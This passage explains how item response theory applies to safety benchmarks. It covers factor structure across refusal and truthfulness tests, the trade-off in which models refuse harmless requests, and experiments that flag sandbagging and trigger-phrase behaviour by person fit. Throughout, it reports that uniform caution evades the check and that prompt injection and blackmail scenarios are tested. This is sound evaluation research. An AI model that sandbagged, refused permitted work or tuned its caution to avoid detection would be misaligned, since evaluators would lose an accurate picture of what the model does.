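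Chance alone produces some inversions, so the inversion rate has to be compared with a baseline. If two language models have 0.8 and 0.7 chances of answering each item correctly, the stronger will fail and the weaker will pass on 14 percent of items, on average. Simulating answers from the fitted response model and counting the inversions provides the baseline. If the real data contain many more inversions, or the same items keep producing them, the response model fails to capture a pattern in the answers.

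A user can also run a small version of Jiang and colleagues' test with simulated answers. The user generates answers for the same number of language models, with the same clusters of ability, as in the real data, then refits the response model and compares the new estimates with the values used to generate the answers. If the estimated difficulties are in a very different order from the ones used, the difficulties estimated from the real data are no more reliable. This check detects only estimation errors, because the simulated answers satisfy all the model's assumptions.

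Holding out whole families of language models tests the predictions better than holding out random rows. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) keeps all language models from one owner on the same side of the split. A user who wants to score future systems can also fit the response model to older language models and test it on newer ones. In both tests, the response model should predict total scores better than a regression on a random sample of the same number of items, and single answers better than each item's average pass rate. If it does not, the simpler method is preferable.

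Resampling shows which differences in rank are too small to rely on. *DualEval* (2026) drew 100 new samples of questions in each subject area and refitted its response model to each. The top three and bottom three language models never moved by more than one rank, but the 95 percent intervals for those in the middle covered four to six ranks in three of the areas. Resampling questions tests the ability estimates, but testing the difficulty estimates requires resampling language models, preferably by family, and checking whether the questions keep their order of difficulty.

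None of these checks can establish that an ability applies to a new kind of task, because they all use answers to the old one. The user needs some answers to the new task to test that. A hundred randomly chosen items from the new task give a score with a standard error of at most 5 points, without assuming that the old ability carries over.

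## Does the general factor extend to safety tests?

The general factor found on ability tests extends only partly to safety tests. Safety tests measure what a language model is willing to do as well as what it can do. They check, for example, whether it refuses to help with a crime, answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, or repeats popular falsehoods. Models that reason better are only slightly more likely to rank high on refusing harmful requests, and some safety tests rank models in nearly opposite orders.

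### Three factors from eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks, with 5,067 usable items. They fitted a two-parameter response model to each benchmark separately, treating the safe answer as the correct one, so each language model received eight abilities. They then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of the 134 language models with complete data, and allowed the factors to correlate. Three factors emerged:

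| Benchmark | What it tests | What scores the answers | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
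| TruthfulQA | Giving truthful answers | Trained text-comparison program | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Trained classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |

A single factor explained 47 percent of the variance, about as much as the general factor in people's test scores, but it fitted the data badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32, far above the usual limit. Three factors explained 77 percent and had a comparative fit index of 0.97. It is uncertain whether there are three, because one version of parallel analysis supported only two factors, as did one criterion in a separate analysis of single items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider it firmly established only that there are at least two abilities.

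The factor names were chosen after the analysis showed which benchmarks grouped together, and the paper describes them as summaries, not validated traits. Some of the groups are odd. For example, Do-Not-Answer tests refusal but shares a factor with TruthfulQA, and the two correlate at 0.52.

The refusal strictness factor correlated at 0.65 with the contextual harm factor and at 0.01 with the truthfulness factor. But AHB, a benchmark in the refusal group, correlated at −0.56 with TruthfulQA. If each benchmark depended only on its own factor, their correlation would be between −0.01 and 0.01. So either at least one of them also depends on another factor, or the three factors don't describe this pair correctly.

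### What an average score hides

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank language models in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

Psychologists often reverse a score to remove a negative correlation, for example when a higher number means a slower reaction. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard raises the average correlation among these three benchmarks from −0.18 to 0.78, but it also gives models points for refusing harmless requests. Together, the three tests then measure strictness well, but a higher score no longer means better behaviour.

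Suppose one language model scores 95, 95 and 20 percent on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and another scores 70 percent on all three. Both average 70 percent, although the first refuses most of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. The average also gives refusing harmful requests twice the weight of answering harmless ones, because two of the three benchmarks measure refusal of harmful requests. If a developer makes a model stricter, and it gains 10 points on each of the first two benchmarks but loses 10 on the third, its average rises by 3.3 points.

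Across all eight safety benchmarks, the average correlation was only 0.10, compared with 0.73 among the ability tests that Ilić and Gignac analysed. If an evaluator replaced the eight benchmarks with eight others that correlated just as weakly with them and with one another, models' old and new average scores would correlate at about 0.47, whereas correlations of 0.73 would bring that figure to 0.96. A ranking by average safety therefore depends much more on which benchmarks the evaluator picks than a ranking by average ability does.

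A language model that became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones could improve on both kinds of refusal, so the trade-off between them is not inevitable. The negative correlation suggests that these models differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well they make that distinction.

A score on a single benchmark can hide the same difference. In R-Judge, a language model labels records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main measure, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.69. Five of the 21 language models they tested scored lower, even though all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

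### Safety and reasoning in the same analysis

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no ability tests, so their factors can't show how safety relates to reasoning. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, used answers from 100 open-weight language models to over 34,000 items from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. It fitted a response model with several abilities, without specifying which ability each benchmark measured. Two main dimensions emerged, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety.

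The direction of such a dimension is arbitrary, and in Ai2's results safer language models have lower values on the safety dimension. With that sign reversed, the correlations for some of the benchmarks are:

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject (harmful requests) | −0.16 | 0.84 |
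| WildGuardTest (harmful requests) | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge) | −0.89 | −0.21 |

Six benchmarks correlated with the safety dimension at 0.84 or more. Their correlations with general reasoning ranged from −0.16 to 0.40, so reasoning accounts for at most 16 percent of the variance in any of them. A high rank on ability tests is therefore a poor guide to whether a language model refuses harmful requests. Ai2's safety benchmarks included no test of truthfulness, so this analysis doesn't show whether more able language models are also more truthful.

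BBQ is the clearest case of a safety test that mostly measures reasoning. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to know. A language model may choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons poorly about what the text supports. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a study of 53 language models, found that BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias tests.

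WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer system. Ai2 counts refusing or not knowing as the safe result, so more capable language models tend to score worse. An evaluator who averages BBQ and WMDP therefore combines a score that rises with reasoning and one that falls with it.

Researchers use the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests a check that doesn't rely on correlations across language models. An evaluator prompts one language model to adopt different personality traits. If its safety score changes while its MMLU score stays the same, the safety benchmark probably measures something besides ability.

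Ai2 also reports that BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79 percent of held-out answers, compared with 70 percent for a simpler method that assumes a language model does as well on each item as on the whole benchmark. This gain is weak evidence for two dimensions, because the simpler method ignores item difficulty, and accounting for difficulty can by itself produce a gain of that size. Ai2 found that the plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at predicting how language models would rank on random held-out items.

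### Disagreement within and between safety benchmarks

Even HarmBench measures more than one tendency. Ai2 found that HarmBench's copyright items, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less closely related to safety than its other items. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found the same division in the answers of 81 language models on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford. They estimated separate abilities for direct requests, requests with added context, and copyright requests. The first two abilities correlated at 0.79, but the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. They suggest that reproducing a copyrighted text depends mostly on whether a model has memorised it.

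The response model with three abilities assigned a typical probability of 77 percent to a held-out answer, compared with 72 percent for the best version with one ability. After the researchers removed the copyright items, separating direct requests from those with context raised the typical probability only from about 75 to 76 percent, so a single ability is a reasonable approximation for the rest of HarmBench.

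Combining the three kinds of request into one score can also make developers look different on particular items. Stewart and colleagues found differential item functioning in 13 items when they matched OpenAI and Anthropic language models by overall score, but in only one item when they matched them by their score on each kind of request. They caution that these narrower scores come from the same items and that matching on them may hide real differences between developers.

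Scores on safety tests for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, correlate even less. Wang and colleagues compared 18 language models on R-Judge, InjecAgent, which tests whether models resist instructions hidden in tool outputs, and AgentHarm, which tests whether they refuse harmful multi-step tasks. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score but recognised only 4 percent of R-Judge's safe records as safe. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak language model can score well without refusing.

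Wang and colleagues' results also show how unreliable small samples are. Among the first seven language models, recognising safe records correlated at −0.64 with the AgentHarm score, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 among all 18. Ability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios among 21 language models, but at only −0.16 when the sample was expanded to 40.

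*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm rather than one underlying competence, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. Low agreement therefore doesn't mean that the benchmarks are bad. Scores near the maximum also weaken correlations. On three of the four HELM Safety datasets that test refusal of harmful requests, language models passed 92 to 94 percent of items on average.

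### Flagging improbable answer patterns

A response model assigns a probability to every pattern of answers, so it can flag patterns that are improbable for a test-taker's estimated ability. Examiners call this person fit. One common statistic starts from the log-likelihood of the observed answers:

$$\ell = \sum_j \left[x_j\log P_j + (1-x_j)\log(1-P_j)\right]$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if the test-taker passed item $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $P_j$ is the chance of passing at the estimated ability. The statistic $l_z$ is $\ell$ minus its expected value, divided by the standard deviation of $\ell$. A strongly negative value means the answers are more surprising than chance would normally make them.

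Suppose a language model has a 0.9 chance on each of five easy items and a 0.1 chance on each of five hard ones. These three patterns all have a total of five:

| Easy items passed | Hard items passed | $l_z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 2 | −3.2 |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used $l_z$ to look for sandbagging, which here means behaving more cautiously in a test than in ordinary use. They prompted language models to be as cautious as possible on all HarmBench items, only on those in their weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the $l_z$ cutoff so that it flagged 10 percent of ordinary language models.

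The check flagged 90 percent of runs with caution in one category and 97 percent of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35 percent of those with caution throughout, because a language model that is more cautious on every item looks like an ordinary, stricter one. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84 percent of these cases, but this requires an earlier estimate the auditor can trust. There were only 30 or 31 runs of each kind, and the researchers acknowledge that language models trained to evade detection may be harder to catch.

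Even a sensitive check produces mostly false alarms when sandbagging is rare. If 10 of 1,000 language models sandbag selectively, the check would flag about nine of them, along with 99 of the 990 that don't.

The check also needs the right value of $P_j$ for each language model. If an auditor fits one ability to all of HarmBench, a language model that refuses dangerous requests but readily writes out song lyrics may look suspicious only because the auditor assumed a single ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided this problem by using only direct requests. A wrong answer key could also make honest answers look improbable, and so could unreliable item estimates, which Jiang and colleagues found in simulations with few language models.

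A cutoff set from ordinary language models allows for some misfit, but only for models like those in the sample. The same sample was used to estimate the item parameters and set the cutoff, so false alarms could be more common for a new model family. A flag is a reason to read the answers and repeat the test, but it doesn't show why the pattern occurred.

### Stable traits or products of the tests?

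Ai2 repeated its analysis from scratch and found the same two dimensions each time, so they are less likely to be an accident of the fitting procedure. A different mix of benchmarks could still produce different dimensions, as Ai2 acknowledges.

Scoring methods may shape the factors as much as behaviour does. In the data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the three factors match three kinds of scoring exactly. Language models scored all four benchmarks in the refusal group, searches for set phrases scored both in the contextual harm group, and smaller trained programs scored both in the truthfulness group. This could explain why Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench, which both test refusal, fell outside the refusal group.

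*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* provides separate evidence for this explanation. In a regression on correlations between benchmarks, a shared format had twice the effect of a shared concept (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). When the researchers distinguished scoring methods only by whether a language model did the scoring, a shared concept no longer predicted higher correlations.

The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is harder to attribute to scoring, because a judge that favours a certain style would tend to raise both scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* also found a strong inverse relation between the two scores, and reports that its findings held for language models released before and after October 2024.

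A pattern can persist across language models even when each one changes a lot. In the sandbagging experiment, a prompt asking for caution on every item raised estimated ability on HarmBench by a median of 1.69 units. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, as the response model assumes, this increase would move an average language model into the top 5 percent. A language model's position on this scale therefore describes the language model together with its prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt needs to test the language model again.

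Individual answers can change between runs even when the prompt stays the same. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the same systems on TruthfulQA again, a median of 25 percent of the marks changed, compared with 2.8 percent on Do-Not-Answer. They attribute some of the change to the scoring, since a small difference in an answer's wording can move it across TruthfulQA's threshold.

The results may also become outdated. Ai2's language models all date from March 2025 or earlier, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write in a post, also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, that future models will need their own calibration. Researchers could still test the scoring explanation directly without new models, by having one judge score the existing answers to all eight benchmarks and then repeating the factor analysis. If Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench then joined the refusal group, the scoring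 methods would have produced at least part of the three-factor structure.
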